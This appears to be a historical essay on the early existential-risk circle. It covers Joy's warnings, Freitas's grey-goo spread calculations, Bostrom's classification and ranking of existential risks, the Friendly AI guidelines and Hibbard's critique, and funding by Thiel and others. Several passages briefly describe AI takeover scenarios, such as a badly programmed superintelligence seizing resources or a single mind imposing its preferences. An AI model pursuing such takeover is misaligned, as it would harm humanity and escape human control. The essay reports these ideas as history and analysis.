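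Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Small groups could also use these technologies, because they require knowledge more than rare materials or large factories. Joy thought the only realistic answer was to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited the US decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent, and wanted inspections and an ethical code under which scientists would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

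Joy began to worry seriously after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. He took much of his account of the danger from the nanotechnologists and quoted Drexler's passage on grey goo. But he rejected Drexler's remedy, an active shield, because he thought it could malfunction and attack living things.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better response. Freitas and Merkle, like Drexler, later argued in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a ban would fail and would mainly slow down responsible groups working on defences. This argument holds only if an effective defence is possible.

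Foresight invited Joy to discuss the Guidelines at a workshop session in May 2000. He suggested that developers be required to carry insurance, and Jacobstein worked the feedback from the session into the next version. Joy was therefore willing to improve voluntary rules even though he wanted something much stricter.

His essay also reached people whom Foresight had not. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) reports that the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. A moratorium would have stopped ordinary materials science as well as work on assemblers, so Foresight had some reason to fear that public alarm would lead to indiscriminate bans.

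### How fast could replicators spread?

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at Zyvex, tried to put numbers on the danger that Joy had publicised. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly grey goo could consume all life on the surface of the Earth. He first ignored every practical obstacle:

1. The smallest plausible replicator that could feed on living things has about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and takes about 100 seconds to copy itself.
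2. Life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and is roughly 23% carbon. That is enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators made mostly of carbon.
3. If new parts start work as soon as they are finished, growth is continuous and the total time is 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Replicators carried by the wind from a single place would need about a month to reach the whole planet, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. Some designs of the time required so much sulphur that its scarcity in living things might slow copying by a factor of up to 41.

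Freitas thought heat was a more important limit. He assumed that replicators would release about 100 million joules for every kilogram they built, or roughly 5 × 10²³ joules for a mass equal to all life on Earth. The planet can lose extra heat only by getting warmer. In his model, an Earth 4 °C warmer sends about 10¹⁶ watts more into space than it receives from the Sun, so replicators that stay within this limit need

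5 × 10²³ J / 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ s,

or around 20 months. Faster replicators would be hotter and easier to detect. He concluded that governments could find an outbreak in time to stop it if they watched carefully.

He recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with non-biological machines that forage and replicate, though not on computer simulations of them. He also wanted satellites to look for unexplained hot spots and a long-term programme to develop defences. Like Drexler in 1990, he thought nobody was likely to build such a replicator by accident.

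The Foresight Institute's *thinking about nanotech accidents* asked people coming to its next gathering to read Freitas's paper first. Finney (2000) had already read it and was not reassured. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, he told the Extropians that the paper's 20-month scenario made no sense, because the replicators would have to eat most of the world without anyone noticing. He also thought Freitas had made the replicators too inefficient, since plants dissipate only about 38 million joules per kilogram of carbon they fix. If replicators released 10 million joules per kilogram instead of 100 million, one of Freitas's faster scenarios would take three weeks instead of seven months.

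Finney mainly objected that replicators are much easier to find than to defeat. Freitas had described a defence in which 10²¹ tiny robots inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney pointed out that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet the replicators it was meant to fight were less efficient than plants. He wrote that grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" before anyone could build such a system.

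Freitas's figures for airborne replicators support Finney's worry. Machines made from elements in the air and powered by sunlight could block out the Sun in two days. They would dim it by 1%, enough for existing instruments to measure, only 3.5 hours before the sky went completely dark. At the same growth rate, much better dust monitors that detected them at a hundred-millionth of their final mass would give only about 14 hours' warning. Freitas proposed catching them with fine nets carried by robots launched from a million sites, but one sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours. He noted that the replicators' growth would slow once they blocked their own sunlight, so the defenders could catch up, but they would have to build the nets and put them in position before the attack.

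Finney also accused Foresight of making "a political decision to downplay gray goo". He offered no direct evidence, and Drexler had given a technical reason for worrying less about accidents. Still, Foresight wanted to attract scientists and avoid a ban, so the accusation is plausible.

Yudkowsky agreed with Finney the next day. He expected the first nanotechnological weapons to be better fighter jets and huge numbers of nuclear missiles, so the world could be at war long before anyone had to fight grey goo. Although he thought Foresight was understating the danger, he shared its dislike of public alarm. He opposed calling for a moratorium because the publicity might lead to a ban on all nanotechnology, and he thought voluntary guidelines were enough for the time being. Yudkowsky was part of the same circle. He signed the message as a member of the Extropy Institute and a Foresight Senior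 Associate, and Freitas had thanked him for comments on an earlier draft.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom's paper on existential risk came out of the same meetings. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he thanks the audience at Foresight's Senior Associates Gathering in Palo Alto, where he presented an early version in April 2001. On 12 May he posted a longer draft to the Extropians' list. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he also asked readers of Foresight's website for comments and suggested that the draft might become a Foresight white paper. The paper appeared in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had started in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

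Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that its owner can recover from. Genocide destroys one people, while thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone but is survivable. An existential risk threatens all of humanity, which could not recover. Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

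Bostrom argued that existential risks need special treatment because people cannot learn from them by trial and error. Markets also provide too little protection, since a person who reduces the risk benefits everyone but cannot charge them for it. If future generations count, the harm includes everything they would lose.

He divided existential disasters into four classes, using "posthuman" to describe a society of people with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours.

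| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Someone releases replicators that destroy the biosphere |
| Crunch | Humanity survives but never becomes posthuman | A world government permanently stops technological progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman society achieves only a small part of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded mind improves itself, takes over and imposes its own preferences |
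| Whimper | A posthuman society gradually loses what makes it valuable | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on unproductive activities |

Bostrom's definition of a crunch depends on transhumanist values. If people lived happily for a million years with the technology of 2002, he would count their failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster. A reader who rejects this judgement can still accept his concern about extinction.

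Bostrom also noted in the paper that someone who especially values the survival of people now alive might regard an 80-year delay in reaching posthumanity as a shriek, unless life extension or cryonics saved those people. He did not endorse this view, but few people outside the circle would have thought to include it.

### The ranked list

Bostrom ranked the possible bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, though he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion:

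1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo
7. Something unforeseen
8. A physics disaster, such as one caused by a particle accelerator
9. A natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

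Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first because he expected destructive replicators to be easier to build than a defence against them. He ranked grey goo lower because engineers could prevent accidents with precautions like those in the Foresight Guidelines, which he cited.

Bostrom lists superintelligence only fourth among the bangs, but he also includes it among the shrieks, where a flawed system might take over and pursue the wrong goals without killing everyone. The first superintelligence might also serve a small group that uses it to impose its own values on the world. Bostrom thought shrieks had a substantial probability and crunches were much less likely than bangs, so AI accounts for more of the total danger than its place among the bangs suggests.

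"Existential Risks", the 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom that defined the field, still put the misuse of nanotechnology at the top of its list of ways humanity could go extinct. Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no separate figures for AI or nanotechnology.

### Choosing the order of technologies

Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a commercially valuable technology that needed no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban works well enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do limited harm, but a single violation of a ban on replicators could be fatal.

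He thought people had more control over the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technological development meant trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. In biology, for instance, people would develop vaccines and sensors as fast as possible while delaying new weapons. In nanotechnology, they would deploy a defence before many independent groups could attack.

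This is a more modest proposal than Joy's, since a delay of a few years would help if the defence arrived in time. But it requires people to tell protective research from dangerous research in advance, which is hard with a general assembler because it could build either shields or weapons.

It also requires someone to enforce the delay. Bostrom imagined a situation in which one laboratory has built an assembler, others will soon follow, designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, and no defence exists. He wanted countries to agree on temporary limits on the use of assemblers, with thorough monitoring. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others would have to use or threaten force. Drexler had rejected conquest because it risked nuclear war. Bostrom's case is narrower because the danger from assemblers is immediate, but a war to enforce the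 limits could be just as destructive.

Bostrom singled out superintelligence as a technology worth speeding up. He accepted that it was dangerous, but thought humanity would have to face that danger eventually. He argued that nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, whereas a superintelligence could give policy advice and shorten the period in which dangerous replicators existed without a defence. But he allowed that nanotechnology might need to come first if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, because it would make uploading much easier.

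Suppose human engineers would need ten years to develop a defence after the first dangerous replicators appeared. A superintelligence that worked ten times faster would cut the dangerous period to one year. But attackers with a similar system could also design weapons ten times faster, so they might get as much done in that year as they would have in ten. The shorter period makes people safer only if the defenders have better AI or can stop attackers from using theirs.

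Yudkowsky had been making much the same argument for developing superintelligence first on the Extropians' list, where Bostrom also posted. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI elsewhere in the paper but not for this argument, so he may have taken it from the list or worked it out himself.

Bostrom probably took one of his examples from Yudkowsky. He describes a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. *Creating Friendly AI* contains a similar example, and Bostrom refers readers to Yudkowsky for more analysis.

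### What Bostrom added

Most of the paper's analysis of nanotechnology comes from the circle, and Bostrom credits it. He cites *Engines of Creation* for active shields, sealed assembler laboratories and the difficulty of regulating small-scale research. His argument that rival states would race to arm and then have a strong reason to strike first comes from Gubrud. He also thanks Gubrud, Freitas and Hanson for comments, and mentions discussions with Joy. These citations and borrowed ideas are much better evidence of influence than his talk at a Foresight meeting.

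The idea of differential technological development has a similar origin. Drexler had wanted active shields in place before others could build dangerous replicators. Bostrom named the idea and applied it to biology, AI and other technologies.

He also drew on sources outside the circle. He repeatedly cited *The End of the World*, a 1996 book on human extinction by the philosopher John Leslie, which he called excellent. A philosopher who had never heard of Foresight could have studied human extinction by reading it. He
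 drew on economists for the problem of protecting everyone at once, and on the history of the Cold War for his account of arms races.

Bostrom's own contribution was to put extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential into one category, and to work out the ethical implications. He also warned against taking comfort in humanity's survival so far. Even if life on most Earth-like planets dies out before intelligence evolves, anyone who wonders about the odds must live on a planet where it survived. This reasoning came from his research on how an observer's existence affects what the observer can see.

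Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from the size of the stakes, which he called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Maxipok does not favour any particular technology. Someone who follows it should work on whichever danger they can reduce the most, and switch to another if the estimates change. People who had worried mainly about nanotechnology could therefore move to AI without giving up their original goal.

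### The Guidelines on Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute's Guidelines on Friendly AI were the AI counterpart to Foresight's guidelines for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* as background to the Institute's guidelines. In both cases, a small non-profit gave developers technical recommendations before anyone had built the dangerous machine, and hoped developers would follow them voluntarily. Yudkowsky had already praised the effect of Foresight's guidelines in his reply to Finney.

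Foresight could try to make a replicator safe by making it depend on something its owner controlled, such as an artificial vitamin, whereas the Institute relied on giving an AI the right goals. An inspector could check for this dependence far more easily than whether an AI had understood its programmers' intentions.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the Institute had failed to see the importance of democratic government in making AI safe. He quoted the Institute's two reasons for rejecting regulation. It expected any rules that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable", and it thought rules were unnecessary because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were most likely to be able to make an AI friendly.

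Hibbard answered that researchers would not choose the goals of the most powerful systems. Those systems would run on $5 billion computers, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Companies and governments would own the systems and give them goals that served profit or political and military power. A researcher who wanted to benefit everyone would not change this, because a rich organisation could hire the researcher, buy the discovery or read about it. A government could also seize the discovery and forbid its publication, as Hibbard said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s.

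He therefore wanted a public movement strong enough to force governments to regulate AI, with an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared such regulation to laws against dangerous cars and pollution.

Hibbard's technical criticism was that the Guidelines used terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly, so an organisation could interpret them to suit itself. He also argued that an AI could apply the full definition of friendliness only after learning an enormous amount about human minds. Until then, programmers would decide what it learned to value, and he expected their employers to decide for them.

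Hibbard was right about who would own the machines, since large companies built the leading AI systems of the 2020s on very expensive computers. The Institute's second reason for rejecting regulation was weak even without this objection, because skill at building a powerful AI does not make someone good at making it safe. Its doubts about Congress were more reasonable, because in 2003 nobody knew how to test whether an AI was friendly, and a regulator cannot enforce a standard that nobody can measure. A regulator could still have required developers to report what they were building.

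The Institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. In the discussion that followed, he accused the Institute's supporters of contempt for the democratic process and the general public. Foresight's participants had at least expected their voluntary rules to become law one day. Two of them, Peterson and the computer scientist Mark Miller, later returned to the question of who should control dangerous technologies. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, which they wrote with Duettmann, explores decentralised ways to reduce the risks from AI and nanotechnology. It opens with James Madison's warning that a government must also be able to control itself.

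Goertzel suggested that Hibbard and the Institute disagreed mainly about how fast the Singularity would happen. If a small team could turn an unimpressive program into a superintelligence in a few weeks, a government would have no time to respond, and almost everything would depend on what the team had decided beforehand. If the change took years and required huge computers, officials could find and inspect the projects, and correct bad rules as they learned more.

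## Shared staff, meetings and donors, 2000 to 2012

For its first few years, the Singularity Institute's research team was little more than Yudkowsky. He was supported financially by Brian and Sabine Atkins, a married couple who had founded the Institute with him in July 2000. In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that personal financial problems would end their support, though both would stay on the board. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that the couple had provided a fellowship of $24,000 a year and a rent-free place to live on their property. He estimated that he would need about $32,000 a year to replace both. Another donor covered the next four months.

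At that rate the fellowship would have cost about $54,000 between the Institute's founding and the end of October 2002. The Atkinses may also have paid for other things, so the total they gave is unknown. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists people who gave at least $5,000 and wish to be recognised, does not include them.

Yudkowsky's search for a replacement helps explain why the Institute had unusual donors. He expected little from big foundations, partly because he thought they were run by "committees whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". He wanted individuals, or small foundations whose founders could decide quickly. People who did not mind looking foolish were probably also more likely than most to support cryonics or molecular nanotechnology, so these causes would likely have shared some donors even if they had no ideas in common.

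### People with more than one affiliation

The Foresight Institute gave the Singularity Institute one of its first audiences. In April 2001, Foresight's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* reported the news from "Senior Associate Eliezer Yudkowsky" and reminded readers about a Singularity interest group at that weekend's Gathering. This was probably the Gathering where Bostrom presented his paper on existential risk. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky had "rushed out" a new version of his seed AI design a year earlier, in time for another Gathering. The date of that Gathering affected when he published, but this isn't evidence that Foresight influenced the design.

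The Institute also looked for support among transhumanists and life extensionists. It sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005. In 2005 it gave talks at events held by the Terasem Foundation and by the Immortality Institute, which Bruce Klein had founded to campaign against involuntary death. MIRI lists gifts of $25,000 from Terasem's founder, Martine Rothblatt.

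In April 2004 the Singularity Institute named Michael Anissimov, who wrote about both AI and nanotechnology, its advocacy director. Two months later, *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology* (Anissimov, 2004) extended a list of risks drawn up by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied how to manage molecular manufacturing. The additions included replicators loose among the asteroids and countries that feed their forests into factories. Anissimov concluded that people could handle such dangers only with "true superintelligence, nothing less". The essay is on a website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

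This is close to Yudkowsky's argument for building AI first, and Anissimov cites Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Vinge. Anissimov also complained that the Center's website largely ignored superintelligence, although its research director, Chris Phoenix, had accepted that self-improving AI might arrive before nanotechnology. The two organisations worried about many of the same machines but had different priorities.

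Ben Goertzel, the Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, had a background in AI. He ran OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI. It started in 2008 with a grant from the Institute and software from his company, Novamente. Google's summer programme for student programmers funded eleven interns. The Institute lost interest in OpenCog after its executive director, Tyler Emerson, left in early 2009.

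Timelines gives dates for most of the appointments in the table below. The source for Ray Kurzweil's seat on the board is *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging! that welcomed the Singularity Institute's growth. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) mentions the fundraising video.

| Person | At the Singularity Institute | Elsewhere in the circle |
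|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder and research fellow from 2000 | Foresight Senior Associate by 2000 |
| Michael Anissimov | Advocacy director from 2004; media director from 2009; left in January 2013 | Extended the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of risks, 2004 |
| Ben Goertzel | Director of research, 2007 to 2010 | Wrote about the Extropians, 2000 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Board member from 2007 | Wrote popular books on life extension |
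| Michael Vassar | President, 2009 to 2012 | Left to found MetaMed, a medical advice company |
| Christine Peterson | Summit speaker, 2006; appeared in the video, 2007 | Co-founder of Foresight |
| Aubrey de Grey | Appeared in the video, 2007; Summit panellist, 2009 | Founder of the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on ageing |
| Peter Thiel | Donor from 2005 or 2006; adviser from February 2006 | Donor to the Methuselah Foundation |

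Some of these roles carried much more power than others. A president can decide what the staff work on, while someone interviewed for a fundraising video mostly lends their name to the cause. De Grey and Peterson, who led longevity and nanotechnology organisations, appear in the table only as speakers and interviewees. Anissimov worked on publicity. The table shows that the Institute's leaders knew the longevity and nanotechnology communities well and sought their approval, but it lists no one who moved from a longevity organisation to direct the Institute's research.

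### Peter Thiel's giving

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payment company PayPal, became the Institute's most important donor of these years. According to some accounts, he met Yudkowsky at a Foresight dinner in 2005. The Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area that February, and Thiel's first offer to match donations opened on 20 December. These dates make the dinner plausible but do not confirm it, since they would fit any meeting in the Bay Area that year.

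| When | Recipient | Thiel's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Singularity Institute | Matched $100,000 in donations |
| September 2006 | Methuselah Foundation | Promised $3.5 million |
| 2007 | Singularity Institute | Gave $125,000 |
| Year to February 2011 | Singularity Institute | Gave $250,000 |
| December 2010 | Eight organisations | Offered to match up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation |

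The 2007 figure comes from *SIAI* (2011), in which a prospective donor worked through the Institute's tax filings. Boing Boing described a $400,000 matching challenge that year as backed by Thiel, but the Institute's own appeal, which Fight Aging! quoted, thanked several "matching fund donors". The filings list $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell in the same year, which together with Thiel's $125,000 comes to $323,000.

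Thiel committed far more to research on ageing than to the Institute. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) reported his promise to the Methuselah Foundation, which was 35 times as large as his matching gift to the Institute earlier that year. MIRI puts the Thiel Foundation's total contributions at $1,627,000, which includes money given after 2012 but is still less than half of that promise. In April 2008 Thiel also pledged $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build self-governing communities at sea.

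The comparison is limited because the promised money may not have been paid in full, and because laboratory research costs much more than employing a few people to think and write. The Institute could hardly have spent $3.5 million. It told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that its expenses were around $500,000 a year and that it had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year. Thiel's $250,000 was therefore between 36% and 50% of its income, so the Institute depended heavily on him, although it received a fairly small part of his giving.

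In December 2010, Thiel brought several parts of the circle together at his fundraiser, "Breakthrough Philanthropy". The eight organisations included the Singularity Institute, Foresight, the transhumanist group Humanity Plus and the SENS Foundation, which carried on de Grey's work on ageing. Among the others were the Seasteading Institute and the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. A reporter estimated that about 200 people came, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser*. If each of them had given $1,000 to every organisation, Thiel would have owed $200,000 for each organisation, or $1.6 million in total.

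Thiel offered the same terms for all eight and let the guests choose among them. He also argued that anyone doing something singular for the first time "will be seen as weird", according to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*. This suggests that he supported both AI safety and life extension partly because he liked ambitious projects that other donors avoided.

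### What the money paid for

The Institute spent its money mostly on people's time. Its filings record grants to Yudkowsky for AI research from 2002 to 2005 and a salary from 2006. According to the filings, no public donations funded the grants, which fits his explanation in 2002 that the Institute would spend a gift on his fellowship only if the donor had requested this.

By February 2011 the Institute was paying Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, its chief operating officer $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost another $15,000 a month, mainly for room and board. Together these came to about $406,000 a year, roughly four-fifths of the Institute's expenses. The Institute also reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, almost as much as Thiel had given in 2007.

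No donor is known to have set the Institute's research priorities. The Atkinses could have done so as founders and directors, and Thiel could give advice, but their positions don't show what they asked for. In 2007 the purpose stated in the Institute's filings changed from creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and building a research community. Thiel had become an adviser the year before, but Goertzel, who had helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", became research director in 2007 and is a likelier source of the new wording.

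The Institute's later research plans also do not seem to follow the priorities of longevity donors. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) proposed work on AI systems that keep stable goals while rewriting themselves, on emulating human brains safely, on modelling AI risks, and on better institutions, including international cooperation to avoid an arms race. Brain emulation is closest to the circle's older interests, because many transhumanists hoped to survive as uploads, but the paper discusses it only as a possible route to safe AI. The paper lists curing disease among the benefits of a Friendly AI, and its research proposals do not include molecular nanotechnology.

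Donors had a large effect on the field by deciding who could afford to work in it. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that without new support he would spend his savings and then look for a job that left him some energy for the Singularity. He said he would consider this a failure, since nobody could realistically do the work part-time. A few tens of thousands of dollars a year let him keep developing his approach to AI risk when hardly anyone else was paid to develop a different one.

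By 2011 the Institute had a wider range of donors. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match $125,000 in donations that winter. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists more backers for the next appeal, including Zahra and Cartmell again, another PayPal co-founder, Luke Nosek, and several people from Yudkowsky's forum, LessWrong. Supporters could now come through the forum's essays on reasoning instead of through Foresight or the Extropians. Some still had ties to the longevity community. The writer who examined the tax filings became interested through the Institute's rationality programmes, but was already a member of the cryonics company Alcor and a donor to it.

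### The Singularity Summits

From 2006 to 2012 the Institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which it had started with Kurzweil and Thiel. The first was at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Its announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, lists Drexler, Peterson, Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky among the speakers, so it partly reunited people from Foresight and the Extropians. The organisers also invited outsiders, including the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, a critic of human enhancement, who took part by video from Maine. Thiel and Emerson moderated.

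Emerson wanted the Summit to widen the discussion of advanced AI. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, he said that "only a small group of scientists are aware of the central issues". The 2007 Summit cost about $101,600, more than four times Yudkowsky's annual fellowship in 2002. Ticket sales and sponsorship gradually came to cover the costs, and the Summit made a surplus in 2010.

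At least one argument from a Summit reappears in the Institute's research. In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a talk there on the nature of self-improving AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues cite the talk and his paper of the following year for the claim that many different goals could lead AIs to threaten people by competing for the resources people need to live. This influence on the Institute came from an AI researcher, and his argument does not depend on any premise about ageing or assemblers.

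Life extension was still on the programme at the 2009 Summit in New York. The New Atlantis describes a panel there with de Grey, Yudkowsky and Thiel on "no particular topic". Vassar asked when each had realised he wanted to change the world. Thiel said he had wanted to be an entrepreneur from a young age and that, once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to join in and "save the world". The three men were presented as having the same kind of ambition, and they could answer the question without explaining how their causes fitted together.

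Foresight was meanwhile becoming more interested in AI. *Nanotech and AI*, a Foresight Institute blog post written shortly before one of the Summits, notes that people at Foresight meetings had argued since the first conference about whether nanotechnology or AI would come first. The post guesses that "real AI" was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that. It compares humanity to children lost in a forest full of wolves, and says that other powerful technologies are like giving the children guns, while a well-built AI could be like giving them an adult. The post thus shared the hope, which Yudkowsky had argued for on the Extropians' list, that a friendly AI would make nanotechnology safer. By this time Foresight was also sponsoring a roadmap for artificial general intelligence.

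In December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, an educational company. Timelines records that one supporter, Joshua Fox, praised the sale because the event "was always off-topic for SI".

### How DeepMind's founders met Thiel

The Summit's most consequential meeting was about raising money for DeepMind, which the neuroscientist and game designer Demis Hassabis founded in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the company, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Summit because he wanted one minute with Thiel. In his lecture, he argued that AI researchers should imitate the brain's software, such as the way it learns by replaying experiences during sleep. DeepMind first appeared in public as a logo on his opening slide.

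Hassabis spoke briefly with Thiel at a party in Thiel's home. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*. That was more than his foundation's total contributions to the Singularity Institute, although he could expect a return on the investment.

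Tallinn also put money into both organisations, but people sometimes exaggerate his part in DeepMind's beginnings. In *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he corrects the title's claim, saying that he took no part in the first funding round and that his fund invested in the second and third, ending up with about 1% of the company.

The Summit clearly helped DeepMind find an investor. The company already existed by then, and the Summit probably did not introduce its founders to AI risk. Legg had warned Yudkowsky in 2008 about faster competitors, and two years later the Institute's main donor was funding DeepMind, which was one of them.

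### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years. Its people had strong ties to the circle. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and FHI researcher Anders Sandberg had chaired its Swedish counterpart. Robin Hanson became a research associate. In November 2006 FHI started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky wrote the essays he later used to start LessWrong. Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote two chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

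FHI's money came from elsewhere. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, credits James Martin, a technology writer who had endowed a new school at Oxford to study the problems of the 21st century. The school gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, about £200,000 a year, which supported Bostrom and three other salaried researchers. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, which studied the ethics of human enhancement from 2006 to 2008. Private donors gave comparatively little.

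Funding affected the research at FHI. Sandberg writes that staff sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills, and felt strong pressure to publish papers other academics would recognise. He quotes a complaint from those years that without more unrestricted donations, "we have to chase academic funding pots". The EU grant pulled FHI towards enhancement, an old transhumanist interest, when its researchers wanted to spend more time on other questions. Outside faculty members on the appointment panels also limited whom FHI could hire. The evidence for outside influence on research is stronger at Oxford than at the privately funded groups in California.

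FHI's turn to AI had more to do with Bostrom's own work. In 2009 he began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI held its first conference specifically about AI in January 2011, where an early manuscript of the book circulated and Hassabis gave a talk. It then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety. In 2011, two years after Bostrom began writing, the Martin School agreed to provide another £1.2 million for research on future technologies.

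## Death, delay and the case for hurrying, 2003 to 2026

While Bostrom was making human extinction an academic subject, he was also campaigning against ageing, and the two causes can conflict. People who fear extinction have a reason to slow down a dangerous technology, but if it would also cure ageing, more people die while it is delayed, as *Engines of Creation* had implied about assemblers. Life extension added this concern about delay to the debate about AI. Neither Good's argument about self-improving machines nor Gubrud's argument about war depends on it.

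In an early essay, "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky complained that 150,000 people were dying worldwide each day. He expected superhuman intelligence to end these deaths.

### The dragon and the missile

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) makes the case against ageing through a fairy tale about a dragon that eats 10,000 people a day, and later 100,000. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims to the dragon, and his adviser on morality says that being eaten fulfils human nature. Meanwhile, the king leads his army against a tiger that has killed one farmer. When scientists finally get the money for a missile, they need twelve years to build it.

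The dragon stands for ageing, and Bostrom calls the search for a cure "an urgent, screaming moral imperative". If the cure arrived in 25 years instead of 24, more people would die in the extra year than live in Canada. He puts the rate at about 70 deaths a minute, which is roughly 100,000 a day or 37 million a year. *The Fable Of The Dragon-Tyrant*, a Fight Aging! post recommending the story, gives a figure of fifty million deaths for a year's delay.

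The fable does not mention AI, and it supports caution as well as haste. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells the king the missile is ready. Launching early would save 700,000 people, but if the missile missed, building another would take about four years. The king sends her back to check everything again. At 100,000 deaths a day, a four-year setback would mean about 146 million deaths, so he is right to wait if the extra week lowers the chance of a miss by at least half a percentage point. After the dragon dies, he regrets only that the project started so late.

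The case for checking is much stronger when the risk is an existential disaster, because nobody could try again afterward, whereas the king could have tried again after a miss.

### Astronomical waste

By the time the fable appeared in a journal, Bostrom had already worked out what delay costs if future people count as much as living ones. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

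1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced molecular nanotechnology, a civilisation could build computers around each star that perform 10⁴² operations per second. Bostrom cites *Nanosystems* for the technology.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and all the stars together could support 10³⁸.
4. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

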